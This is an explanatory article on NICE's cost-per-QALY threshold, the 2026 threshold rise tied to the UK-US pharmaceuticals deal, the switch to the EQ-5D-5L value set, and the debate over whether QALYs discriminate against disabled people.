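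NICE at first declined to name a fixed limit, and its committees judged treatments case by case. The range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY grew out of those judgements, and NICE later wrote it into its methods. It did not derive the range from evidence about what the NHS gives up to pay for new treatments. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was partly because nobody had that evidence when NICE began.

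Rather like case law, a range of this kind keeps each committee's decisions roughly consistent with the last committee's and shows companies what price is likely to be accepted. But nothing in its history explains why the limit should be £20,000 rather than £12,000 or £45,000.

NICE says the threshold stayed frozen for so long because government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, and no government in 26 years had chosen to change the standard figure. Yet ministers needed new regulations in 2026 before they could direct NICE to use a different one. It seems that for most of the threshold's life, NICE considered it the government's decision even though the government had no formal power to set it.

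There were also practical reasons to leave it alone. Governments had let NICE pay more in particular cases, mainly for severe and very rare diseases, which took some pressure off the standard range. Drug companies and patient groups wanted a higher figure, academic studies pointed to a lower one, and a move in either direction would have started a fight. Before the trade deal, NICE was still describing the range as fixed until at least the end of 2028, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE contribution to the cost per QALY threshold debate?*

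The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug companies' trade body, calculates in *We're not doing everything we can* that £30,000 in 1999 was equivalent to about £56,794 in 2024. By that calculation, inflation had reduced the real value of the top of the threshold range by 47%. The ABPI wanted a threshold of £40,000 to £50,000.

### The two things a threshold can mean

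A threshold can represent either opportunity cost or society's willingness to pay, and whether it should follow inflation depends on which one it represents. NICE uses its threshold mainly to represent opportunity cost, but accepts that in practice it also indicates to companies how much the NHS will pay.

The British government has an official figure for each. The Treasury's guide to spending decisions values a QALY at £70,000, while the health department assumes that existing NHS services can produce one for £15,000. (Both figures appear in ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*.)

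These figures are consistent. Suppose a family would pay up to £70 for a bag of groceries, and its usual shop charges £15. The family might sensibly spend more on groceries, but it has no reason to pay £30 for the same bag at another shop, because it would get less food for its money. In the same way, the Treasury's £70,000 is a good argument for a larger NHS budget, but it doesn't justify paying £30,000 per QALY for a new drug out of a budget that could buy QALYs for £15,000.

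The ABPI is right that the threshold should rise with prices if it represents willingness to pay. If it represents opportunity cost, someone has to measure it again, because the NHS may have become better or worse at turning money into health. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues add that adjusting an old estimate for inflation assumes that the displaced services, and the needs of the patients who relied on them, have stayed the same. NICE's range was never an estimate of opportunity cost, so there was no earlier estimate to adjust.

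### Measuring what the NHS gives up

Karl Claxton, an economist who had sat on one of NICE's appraisal committees, led the first attempt to estimate how changes in NHS spending affect the health of all its patients. The University of York announced the result in *Research says approval of new drugs by NICE* (2015).

His team started with records of how much each local health body in England spent on each group of diseases, such as cancers or circulatory problems, and how many people died from diseases in each group. Areas with sicker people tend to get more money, so simply comparing deaths in high- and low-spending areas can make spending look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore adjusted for local need and used statistical methods to isolate differences in spending that ill health had not caused.

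That produced an estimate of how many deaths a given change in spending prevents. The team converted these deaths into years of life and then into QALYs. The second conversion is the weakest part of the method. Death records don't show pain or depression, so the researchers had to infer much of the effect on quality of life from the effect on mortality. Dividing the change in spending by the change in QALYs gave £12,936 per QALY, usually rounded to £13,000.

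The health gained or lost when the NHS spends an amount $C$ on a new treatment is then

$$\text{net QALYs} = \frac{C}{p} - \frac{C}{k}$$

where $p$ is the treatment's cost per QALY and $k$ is the cost at which existing services produce one. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported the York team's own example of a drug that costs the NHS £10 million. At £30,000 per QALY it provides 333 QALYs, and other patients lose 773. The net loss is 440 QALYs.

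The same sum for other prices shows how much depends on $k$:

| Cost per QALY of the new drug | QALYs gained for £10 million | Net effect if $k$ is £12,936 | Net effect if $k$ is £15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 773 | 0 | +106 |
| £20,000 | 500 | −273 | −167 |
| £25,000 | 400 | −373 | −267 |
| £30,000 | 333 | −440 | −333 |
| £35,000 | 286 | −487 | −381 |

These figures also change the result for the invented cancer drug in the earlier worked example. At a threshold of £25,000, the drug produced a net gain of 0.4 QALYs per patient. At £12,936, with the same price and benefits, it displaces 3.1 QALYs to add 2, so the population loses 1.1 QALYs for every patient treated.

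A later study in The Lancet applied this reasoning to the drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. According to LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS new medicine spending* (2024), the drugs provided 3.75 million QALYs at a cost of £75 billion, and the same money could have produced 5 million through existing services, a net loss of 1.25 million. The drugs cost £20,000 per QALY on average, which is the bottom of NICE's range, so the loss depends entirely on the study's assumption that existing services could produce a QALY for less, at £15,000.

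The ABPI replied, in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, that companies pay some of the money back. They returned £6.5 billion to the NHS between 2019 and 2023. These repayments matter, but companies would have had to return about £19 billion of the £75 billion to cancel the loss, and most of the £6.5 billion came after the period the study covered.

### How far to trust the estimate

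The most detailed recent criticism is *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a reply to Claxton's later work on the trade deal. It argues that the York figures describe the average effect of past changes in spending across local health systems. A manager who sees a budget squeeze coming years ahead might cut the least useful services first, so patients would lose less than the average suggests. The figures also assume a fixed NHS budget, although a government can add money.

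Both points are fair, and the first is stronger. But the York estimate would have to be wrong by a large margin to justify the old threshold. A drug that costs £30,000 per QALY adds as much health as it displaces only if the displaced services were producing QALYs at £30,000 each, which is 2.3 times the York estimate.

Most later estimates are lower still. The same critics put the York group's published range at about £6,000 to £13,000. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues say that estimates have "converged remarkably" across methods and data. But the studies they cite share several authors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rival teams would be. The health department raised the £12,936 estimate to £15,000, partly to allow for uncertainty and partly to update the prices. Its working figure was therefore already below the bottom of NICE's range when ministers decided to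 raise that range.

### What the trade deal changed

By the autumn of 2025 drug companies were threatening to take investment out of Britain over the prices the NHS paid, and the US government was threatening tariffs. The agreement of 1 December gave British exports of medicines and medical devices a zero tariff in the United States for three years. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, a BMJ article of July 2026, set out what the UK agreed to in return:

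- NICE's standard range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.
- Companies would repay less to the NHS under a scheme that limits its total bill for branded medicines. The repayment rate fell from about 23% of sales in 2025 to 14.5% in 2026.
- Spending on new medicines would rise from 0.3% of national income to at least 0.6% by 2036.

The government also backed a new value set, on a separate timetable.

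NICE (2025) estimated that the higher range would let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. Several economists expect the main effect to be on the 70 or so it already recommends each year. Because the threshold is public, a company that would have sold a drug at £30,000 per QALY can now ask for £35,000. If it succeeds, the extra £5,000 buys no additional health, and at the department's own figure of £15,000 per QALY, other patients lose a third of a QALY.

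The NHS got no new money to cover this. The health department told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*NICE medicines thresholds*) that the funds would come from the increase it had already received in the 2025 spending review. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, promised not to cut services to pay for the deal. Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, replied that even money not yet allocated could produce more health if the NHS spent it on shortening waiting lists.

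The new range took effect on 24 March 2026. NICE applied it to new appraisals and those under way, but did not reopen old refusals. At first it covered only technology appraisals, which NICE uses mostly for medicines. NICE was still waiting to hear whether the range would also apply to its clinical guidelines. Until it does, the NHS is officially willing to pay £5,000 more for a QALY from a new drug than for one from a change in, say, physiotherapy.

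### The power to set the number

To carry out the deal, ministers gave themselves a power to direct NICE's threshold, and removed NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from such a direction. They held a five-week consultation on both proposals, which drew 203 responses. Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) breaks down the answers by who gave them:

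| Respondents | Agreed that the power should cover all NICE guidance on spending | Disagreed with dropping the duty to consult |
|---|---|---|
| 80 professionals | 18% | 76% |
| 76 organisations | 66% | 79% |
| 47 members of the public | 13% | 72% |
| All 203 | 34% | 76% |

People who respond to a government consultation are not a representative sample, so the totals are a poor measure of public opinion, but comparing the groups is more informative. Most organisations, about half of which were businesses, wanted ministers to have a wide power over the threshold, while most individuals did not. But large majorities of every group, including the one with the most to gain from the change, wanted NICE to keep consulting.

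Some respondents wanted ministers to direct NICE's discount rate as well as its threshold. The government refused. It argued that the threshold is a matter of public policy, because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments, whereas NICE should choose its other methods independently and on the evidence. NICE therefore "could not meaningfully consult" on the threshold, since that would undermine the position that elected ministers decide it. NICE may still consult on how to put a direction into practice.

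The department said that none of the concerns should materially change its proposals. It limited the power to technology appraisals and the separate programme for very rare diseases. Ministers also promised to "engage as appropriate" before using the power again, which commits them to very little.

### Early signs of benefit

In July 2026 the ABPI announced in *Access* (2026) that nine treatments that would not otherwise have reached NHS patients had done so in the first three months. In November it estimated that the higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

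A backlog inflated the count of nine drugs in three months, so comparing it with NICE's forecast of three to five a year is misleading. After the December announcement, NICE paused any appraisal in which a drug failed under the old range and might pass under the new one, then decided on those drugs together in the spring. A full year of decisions will be a better test.

The same problem affects an early count by two consultants, Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's increased cost-effectiveness thresholds improved technology appraisal outcomes?* They found that 42% of appraisals ended in a recommendation in the three months after the change, compared with 33% in 2025. These percentages are much lower than the 91% that NICE reports, at least partly because they include appraisals that ended when the company submitted no evidence. With 54 appraisals in the later period, the improvement is about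 five decisions. The share of appraisals that companies abandoned also fell, from 24% to 19%. If that fall lasts, it would be a gain for patients, because they can't benefit from a drug that its maker never puts forward.

### Estimates of harm

The economists' figures are much larger. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that if the deal cost the NHS in England £1 billion a year, cuts to other services would cause about 4,500 more deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually. To make up for that, each of the ABPI's 15,000 patients would have to gain eight QALYs, which few drugs provide. But the estimate implies that existing services produce a QALY for about £8,400. At the department's figure of £15,000, the loss would be 67,000 QALYs and each patient would need to gain about four and a half, which is still a large gain for a drug. The comparison is rough because the £1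 billion covers more than the threshold.

Cross and colleagues calculated that, if the government met its spending targets and the economy grew by 1.5% a year, the deal would cost the NHS in England an extra £8.8 billion a year by 2036, or £44.7 billion in total. They estimated that spending that money on existing services could have prevented 229,000 deaths. For comparison, they give 137,000 excess deaths for the first 27 months of the covid-19 pandemic. Claxton had already told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that deaths from the deal would overtake those from covid by 2033.

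Most of the 229,000 comes from the commitment to double the share of national income spent on new medicines, so the figure is not the effect of adding £5,000 to the threshold.

A more serious objection in the published reply is that Cross and colleagues count the health lost elsewhere but not the health that the new medicines provide. If every extra pound bought additional health at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and existing services would have produced it at £15,000, the medicines would offset between 43% and 60% of the loss. They would offset far less if much of the money went on higher prices for drugs that were coming anyway. Cross and colleagues have therefore overstated the net harm, but some net harm remains on the department's own figure of £15,000.

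The reply's point about patents could matter more. Drug prices often fall by over 90% once competitors can copy a drug, and the NHS keeps getting the benefits at the lower price from then on. A medicine that looks like bad value over eleven years may therefore be good value over forty. This strengthens the case for the deal only where it brings medicines that Britain would otherwise have missed or received late, and nobody yet knows how many there will be.

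The reply also applies the same calculation to the pay rises that hospital doctors in training won between 2023 and 2026, to show that the method yields alarming totals for any large NHS commitment. It gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths by assuming one death per £153,000, but the estimate of 229,000 deaths from £44.7 billion implies about £195,000 per death. At that rate, the total for the pay rises would be nearer 77,000 to 92,000. The comparison is still a good reason to drop the pandemic rhetoric, but it is a weaker objection to the estimate itself, because pay rises do use up money that could have treated patients.

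The new pricing also has benefits outside the health service. AstraZeneca, which had paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in September 2025, announced £300 million of investment in Britain in April 2026. Both its chief executive and the prime minister attributed the investment to the new pricing. But Cross and colleagues note that a US Supreme Court ruling has since cut the tariff Britain was trying to avoid from 100% to 10%, so the exemption is worth much less than when ministers paid for it.

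The health department has not published its assessment of the deal's effects. Cross and colleagues want it published, and so do their critics.

### The court challenge

In May 2026 two campaign groups, Global Justice Now and Just Treatment, threatened to sue over the legislation, calling it "unlawful and undemocratic" (Pye, 2026, *Campaigners threaten legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence*). They object to how ministers made the change as well as to its content, because ministers used secondary legislation, which Parliament examines much less closely than a full Act.

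The government defended its position in reply to the groups' first legal letter, and they filed for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted within the law. Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026), last updated on 3 June 2026, said the groups were waiting for the court's permission for a full hearing. Even if they win, the old range might not return, since Parliament could create the same power by passing an Act.

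### Who should set it?

The old range of £20,000 to £30,000 is hard to defend. NICE never explained why those were the right figures, and kept them for a decade after the York study gave good reason to think them too high. Voters who disliked the range could not vote anyone out over it. The government is right that elected people should make the choice between health and other public aims. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, also accepts this, arguing that the threshold should reflect society's priorities, which may include attracting research and supporting economic growth.

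But the argument covers only one of the threshold's two meanings. Ministers may decide how much health to give up in return for investment or lower tariffs, but how much health the NHS loses when it pays £35,000 for a QALY is a question of fact. NICE's net health benefit calculation uses the threshold as a measure of that loss. Since March 2026 the calculation has therefore assumed that the NHS loses less health per pound than it did the month before, solely because of a trade agreement.

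Vallejo-Torres and colleagues want economic evaluations to use the best available estimate of opportunity cost instead. That seems right, and ministers could still control the limit. NICE could use a figure of £15,000 per QALY to report how much health other patients would probably lose if the NHS funded a drug, and then apply whatever limit ministers had set. Anyone could then see how much health ministers were giving up for each drug.

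The new arrangement resembles Oregon's division of labour, except in who has to find the money. Oregon's legislators had to fund any extra treatments from the same budget, whereas British ministers raised the price limit and left the NHS to cover it from sums they had already announced. The patients who gain can be identified by their disease and new drug, but those who lose are spread across every other service, and most will never know they were affected.

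OHE thinks ministers should receive evidence through a regular, open process before they change the figure, and that each change should come with a statement of what it is meant to achieve. The 2025 decision had neither, apart from broad claims about access and investment. Ministers, whom voters can remove, now set the threshold. That is an improvement, but their first decision was based on no more published evidence than NICE's original range was, and on much less than was available.

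Pressure for another rise is likely. The head of the ABPI has called the deal "only the first step", and under its terms a working group of officials and industry representatives is to put further changes in place by January 2029, around when the three years of zero tariffs end. But NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, told the Financial Times that further increases would bring diminishing returns and that there are better ways to support the industry, according to Bangor University's *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (2026).

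## Whose answers decide how bad an illness is?

The threshold puts a price on a QALY, but the number of QALYs a treatment provides depends on utility values, which come from interviews with the public. Until August 2026, NICE relied on interviews from 1993. In a sample of past decisions, replacing these with interviews from 2023 raised the cost per QALY of one group of treatments by about 60%, a far bigger change than the one the trade deal made to the threshold.

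### From a questionnaire to a number

Patients describe their health on a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which has five headings: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, patients choose one of five levels under each heading, from no problems to extreme problems. *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), a press release from ISPOR, a society of health economists, explains that the answers form a five-digit code. Full health is 11111, the worst state is 55555, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible codes.

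To put a value on a code, interviewers use a task called time trade-off. They ask someone to imagine living in that state for ten years and then dying, and offer a shorter life in full health instead. They vary the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. Suppose that happens at seven years. Seven years at a utility of 1 are then worth the same as ten years at the unknown utility $u$:

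$$10u = 7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 0.7$$

This calculation assumes that people would trade the same proportion of their remaining years for better health, however many years they have left. This assumption, called constant proportional trade-off, may not hold. Someone who would trade three years out of ten might refuse to trade any of their last two.

Some people would rather die at once than live in the state at all, so the interviewer needs another question for them. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, describe the one used in the latest British survey. The interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of the ten bad ones, and finds out how many healthy years on their own would be just as good as the whole twenty. Someone who settles on four is giving up six healthy years to avoid the bad ones:

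$$10 + 10u = 4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = -0.6$$

The lowest answer anyone can give is zero years, which makes the utility −1.

The 3,125 states were too many to put to the public this way, so Rowen's team chose 102, and each of their 1,200 participants valued ten. A statistical model estimated the rest. It starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem, with four possible deductions under each of the five headings, or twenty in all. To use invented figures, suppose the model deducts 0.05 for slight problems with mobility, 0.08 for some problems with usual activities and 0.25 for severe pain. The state 21341 then has a utility of 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, even if no interviewer asked about it.

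A value set is therefore a small learned model of what people prefer, with about twenty parameters fitted to about 12,000 answers. Each person gives ten answers, which tend to resemble each other, and the fitting allows for this. It also treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or worse", because the task can't record anything lower.

Adding up deductions this way assumes that severe pain lowers a person's utility by the same amount whether or not they are also depressed. Critics of an earlier British value set objected to this assumption. Rowen and colleagues replied that they knew of no evidence in existing data that such combinations mattered enough to include, and that testing every combination would take an unmanageable number of health states.

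### The public or the patients

NICE takes the values from the public. The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the NHS and anyone might need it. A healthy person doesn't know which illness they will get, so they have no reason to favour one group of patients over another.

Most of the people who answer are guessing. People who live with a chronic illness or disability often rate their lives higher than other people expect, as federal lawyers pointed out in the Oregon dispute. Healthy people may picture the shock of becoming ill and overlook the years afterwards, when patients learn new ways of doing things and their priorities change.

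The task is also a poor fit for the argument about taxpayers. Interviewers ask people to imagine their own health and remaining years, and don't ask how the NHS should treat others. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that these two questions get different answers. When researchers ask how the health service should care for people at the end of life, many respondents put improving quality of life ahead of extending life. If respondents are only imagining being a patient, actual patients seem better placed to answer.

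But patients' answers can also mislead, because patients sometimes adapt to illness by expecting less. A man with bad knees who has stopped thinking about the hills he used to climb may say he is content, though he would still be glad to have his knees fixed. A health service that relied on his answer would conclude that treating him would do little good.

Using patients' higher ratings strengthens the case for keeping ill people alive but weakens the case for relieving their symptoms, an effect that campaigners for patients' valuations may not expect. The arthritis operation in the first worked example raised patients from 0.6 to 0.8 for twenty years, a gain of 4 QALYs. If patients rate their lives before the operation at 0.7, the gain falls to 2 QALYs. The cancer drug kept people alive for four more years at 0.5, a gain of 2 QALYs. If those patients rate their lives at 0.6, the gain rises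 to 2.4 QALYs.

No source of values avoids both problems. The 2023 survey included people with and without health problems, so patients had some say. But someone who knows migraine well may still be guessing about what it is like to lose the ability to wash or dress.

### One value set refused, another adopted

The 1993 interviews used an older version of the EQ-5D, which had three levels under each heading and 243 possible codes. The five-level version came out in 2009 and spread through clinical trials, but it had no British values.

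Devlin, Shah and colleagues supplied a value set for England in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), using interviews with 996 people. They combined time trade-off with a second task, in which people chose between two health states. Because the value set would influence so much public spending, the authorities commissioned a research unit at the universities of Sheffield and York to review its quality.

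In the published version of the review, *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo reported that the statistical model was "unidentified", meaning that the data could not determine a single answer, and that the computation had failed to converge. They recommended collecting new data. Other critics noticed that answers bunched at the easiest values to give (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1), and that some people gave worse health states higher values than better ones. The survey received responses from 47.7% of the addresses sampled.

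Van Hout, Mulhern and Feng (2020) defended their value set in a reply also called *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, arguing that many of the criticisms were misleading, mistaken or irrelevant. In an outside assessment, *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, Fiebig (2019) called the review very thorough, but noted that some of its complaints applied to value sets in general and thought the two sides would have to find "some sensible middle ground".

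NICE declined to use the England values and told companies to keep collecting five-level answers and convert them. A statistical model predicted how the same patients would have filled in the three-level questionnaire, and analysts then applied the 1993 values. This method sometimes gave worse health a higher utility. In a November 2026 conference paper, *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues checked all 12,500 ways in which a patient can get worse by one level under one heading. The converted utility rose in 11.4% of them, which never happens with the new value set.

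Rowen's team designed the replacement survey to address the complaints. They dropped the second task, which had drawn much of the criticism, and used about 13 interviewers, compared with 48 in the England study. If an interviewer rushed the explanations or broke other rules in 40% or more of their interviews, the team discarded the data from those interviews and retrained the interviewer. At the end, participants saw their ten health states in the order their answers implied and could flag any they would reconsider. The analysts excluded the flagged answers.

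The interviews ran from January to September 2023, and 92% were held by video call. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities weigh more heavily in the results than they did in the 1990s. OHE adds that mobility and self-care weigh less, and that pain is still the biggest concern overall.

NICE opened a four-week consultation on the new values on 15 April 2026. On 27 August it confirmed in an interim methods statement that it would adopt them (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*).

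### Why the values rose and the gains shrank

Before adopting the new set, NICE commissioned a study of how it would have affected past decisions. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, obtained the economic models behind 39 decisions from 37 appraisals published between 2016 and August 2024. They replaced each utility value with an estimate of what it would have been under the new system and changed nothing else in the models. The estimates drew on a survey of 50,000 people who had filled in both versions of the questionnaire.

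| Type of treatment | Decisions | Mean change in QALYs gained | Mean change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Not cancer, extends life | 11 | Mixed: up in 7, down in 4 | Mixed: down in 7, up in 4 |
| Not cancer, improves quality of life only | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

Every cancer treatment now looked better and every treatment in the bottom row looked worse. Yet almost all the utility values in the models had gone up, including those for the patients whose treatments looked worse.

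This is because low values rose more than high ones. When a treatment only improves quality of life, the QALYs gained depend on the gap between a patient's utility with it and without it, and that gap narrows if the lower figure rises more. When a treatment extends life, the whole utility of each added year counts, so any rise in utility increases the QALYs gained.

A simple rule shows how this works. Suppose the new values shrink every patient's distance from full health to 62.5% of what it was:

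$$u_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.625\,(1 - u_{\text{old}})$$

The two invented treatments from the first section would then change as follows, with their prices and survival times held fixed:

| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the cancer | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| Cancer drug: four more years of life | 2 QALYs, at £20,000 each | 2.75 QALYs, at £14,545 each |
| Arthritis before the operation | 0.6 | 0.75 |
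| Arthritis after the operation | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Operation: twenty years of better health | 4 QALYs, at £18,000 each | 2.5 QALYs, at £28,800 each |

All three utility values are higher than before, and the operation has lost 37.5% of its benefit. The drug's benefit rises more than that of the cancer treatments in the study because its patients start from a low utility. For patients at 0.75, the same rule raises the benefit of extra life by 12.5%, which happens to match the study's average.

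Under this rule, a treatment's new gain equals 0.625 times its old QALY gain plus 0.375 times the years of life it adds, as if NICE had begun to count plain years of life alongside QALYs. This also explains the mixed results in the middle row of the study, where treatments offered both kinds of benefit in varying proportions.

The real relationship is less regular, and some pairs of health states rank in the opposite order in the two value sets. The value of the worst possible state barely changed, from −0.594 to −0.567. Part of the spread in the old values came from an extra deduction of 0.269 for anyone with extreme problems under any heading. A treatment that got a patient out of extreme pain regained that 0.269 on top of the usual gain for reducing pain, provided the patient had no other extreme problems.

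NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, a set of questions and answers for the public, suggests that people now care more about staying alive than they did in 1993, but notes that the questionnaire, the interview methods and the statistics changed as well. Nobody has separated these causes, so the case for the new values, which is fairly good, rests mainly on the better survey.

### How NICE and the industry read the effect

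In its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the review published for the consultation, NICE accepts that the median rise in cost per QALY for quality-of-life treatments, about 59%, is substantial, but it doesn't expect much harm to patients' access. The estimate comes from only 11 decisions. Most of the treatments had very small QALY gains, so NICE argues that even a modest price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY.

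That is true only of some drugs. To offset a 37.5% fall in benefit, the company has to cut the drug's extra cost over current care by 37.5%. If a new drug costs £10,000 and replaces one that costs £9,000, a £375 price cut, less than 4%, is enough. If it replaces a cheap cream, the company has to cut the price by more than a third. NICE says its data on confidential prices support its optimism, but outsiders can't check the data.

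NICE also tested the new values only on medicines, although they will apply to its clinical guidelines too. It expects the same pattern there, but cancer accounts for 56% of its recent medicine appraisals and only 9% of its guidelines, so the losses could well be more common in guidelines.

The ABPI checked 71 appraisals itself and found the same split between therapy areas. Lamb, writing for the ABPI, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines or face new restrictions. The ABPI wants close monitoring, and further measures if the change keeps medicines from patients. Its argument is about access to its members' products, but the direction of the effect is not in dispute.

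The higher threshold doesn't make up the difference for quality-of-life treatments. On the study's averages, a quality-of-life treatment that just meets the new upper limit of £35,000 per QALY would have cost about £21,700 per QALY under the old values, when the limit was £30,000. A cancer drug at the new limit would have cost about £39,400. Together, the two 2026 reforms have made NICE considerably more generous to cancer drugs and considerably stricter with treatments for conditions such as migraine, eczema and ulcerative colitis.

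NICE's equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), admits a "disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, whose treatments don't lengthen life. It names multiple sclerosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy among the conditions that may be affected. In response, NICE promised to brief and train its committees, and to remind them of their existing powers to be flexible about health inequalities and to accept other questionnaires where the EQ-5D works badly.

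### Which illnesses count as severe

The new values also affect the severity modifier, which depends on the QALYs patients stand to lose. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava recalculated 57 decisions in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* (2026). They found that the weight changed in two, falling from 1.7 to 1.2 in both.

One concerned nusinersen for a form of spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic muscle-wasting disease. The economic model started with children aged four. Their expected loss fell from 18.6 QALYs to 14.8, below the 18 required for the higher weight. Patients who live for many years in poor health gain a little utility in each of those years, so their calculated loss falls a lot. The other concerned a drug for advanced bowel cancer. Its patients' expected loss of future health fell from 95.3% to 94.8%, just below the 95% cut-off, which reduces the drug's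 weighted benefit by 29%.

Wailoo and colleagues found that the number of QALYs lost rose slightly for most cancer patients, rather than falling. These patients have so little time left that higher utility values add almost nothing to the QALYs they can still expect, but add more to the QALYs they would have had in good health.

Most weights stayed the same, mainly because the bands are wide. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, the expected loss nearly halved, from 6.4 QALYs to 3.4, but patients need to lose at least 12 to qualify for any extra weight on this measure. The broader problem OHE raises is that NICE calibrated the modifier using the old values, so it is unclear whether the modifier still costs the NHS what NICE intended.

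### What the delay bought

Eight years passed between the England value set and the adoption of its replacement. The strongest evidence that the wait was worthwhile is the value of the worst health state, which is −0.567 in the new set and was about −0.28 in the rejected one. If NICE had accepted the England values, it would probably have understated how bad the most severe illnesses are.

NICE also learned what effects the change would have before making it, and published the unfavourable ones as well as the favourable ones. An independent team checked the survey data at several stages, which matters because the field is so small. Rowen works at the same Sheffield research centre as Hernández Alava and Wailoo, who had criticised the England values and later assessed the effects of the new ones. The foundation behind the EQ-5D paid for the survey, whereas public money had paid for the England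 study.

But the delay did not change the overall pattern. Biz and colleagues say their main findings agree with an earlier study that tested the rejected England values on 20 appraisals. Officials therefore knew years ago that five-level values would favour treatments that extend life over those that improve it, and they could have used the delay to decide how to respond. If the new values are right, the old ones overstated the benefit of the quality-of-life treatments in the sample by about 60% and understated the benefit of the cancer drugs by about 11%.

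Much of the delay also had little to do with checking answers. The interviews took nine months, and the results came out two and a half years after they ended.

NICE said it would use the new values only in evaluations starting after the change, and would not review existing recommendations just to apply them. A new eczema drug may therefore have to meet a tougher standard than the drugs already on the market did.

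## Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people, and did the repairs work?

The value set that NICE adopted in 2026 raised most utility values, but any measure of quality has to value some health states below 1, which reduces the QALYs gained by keeping people in those states alive. Ten added years come to 6 QALYs for a patient with a utility of 0.6 and 10 QALYs for a patient in full health. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, a health service would pay up to £150,000 to treat the first patient and up to £250,000 to treat the second, although both want to live and would die without treatment.

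In practice the difference affects groups more than individuals. NICE assesses a drug for its average patient, so a wheelchair user with pneumonia gets the same antibiotics as anyone else. People whose illness leaves them disabled even after treatment, such as those with muscular dystrophy, lose out as a group. But if an intensive-care unit ranked individual patients by QALYs, the wheelchair user would lose out directly.

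The objection also applies only to extending life. When a treatment improves health, people who start with a lower quality of life can gain more QALYs. Raising someone from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years gains 3 QALYs, while someone who starts at 0.9 can gain at most 1 over the same period.

### Double jeopardy

Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, imagines an accident victim who will survive with paraplegia if doctors treat him, and a rival patient who would regain perfect health for about five years if treated instead. Both want to live as long as they can. If the accident victim's remaining years score fewer QALYs, the rival is treated and he dies. Harris calls this "double jeopardy" because the victim has already lost the use of his legs, and that disability then counts against him when he needs treatment to survive.

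The example works only if the paraplegic's utility is very low. At 0.6, he would outscore his rival by living eight and a half years, and many accident victims live far longer than that. But if the two had the same life expectancy, the paraplegic would always lose, which is enough to support the argument.

Harris accepts using QALYs to choose between two treatments for the same patient, but not to choose which patient to save. I might prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort. But if treatment would give me the three uncomfortable years or you the healthy one, and the hospital can save only one of us, my preference doesn't commit me to agreeing that it should save you. Harris concludes that a health service should try to save as many lives as possible, rather than as many life-years.

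That rule has unattractive results of its own. At a similar total cost, it puts six people who could each live one more year ahead of one person who could live seven more years, or even fifty. Harris would also normally fund life-saving treatment before treatment that only improves life. Many disabled people would do badly under that priority, because pain relief and better wheelchairs would have to wait until the health service had paid for nearly everything that postpones death.

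Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson defended QALYs in 1995 with a test borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. Suppose you will be one of two dying patients, and only one can be treated. With treatment, one would live ten years at a quality of life of 0.6 and the other ten years at 1. You have an even chance of surviving whichever patient the rule saves. A rule that saves the healthier patient gives you an expected 5 QALYs and a rule that saves the other gives you 3, so self-interest favours saving the healthier patient.

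Harris (1995) replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* that QALYs were still open to his objection. Singer's group answered in *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, which says that the QALY approach implicitly assumes not all lives are of equal value, but defends the approach anyway.

The veil argument also seems to justify saving rich patients before poor ones, since the same self-interested chooser would want hospitals to do this if money makes life go better. A defender of QALYs can answer that only health should count, but that restriction is itself a view about fairness, and the veil was supposed to be the way to decide what is fair.

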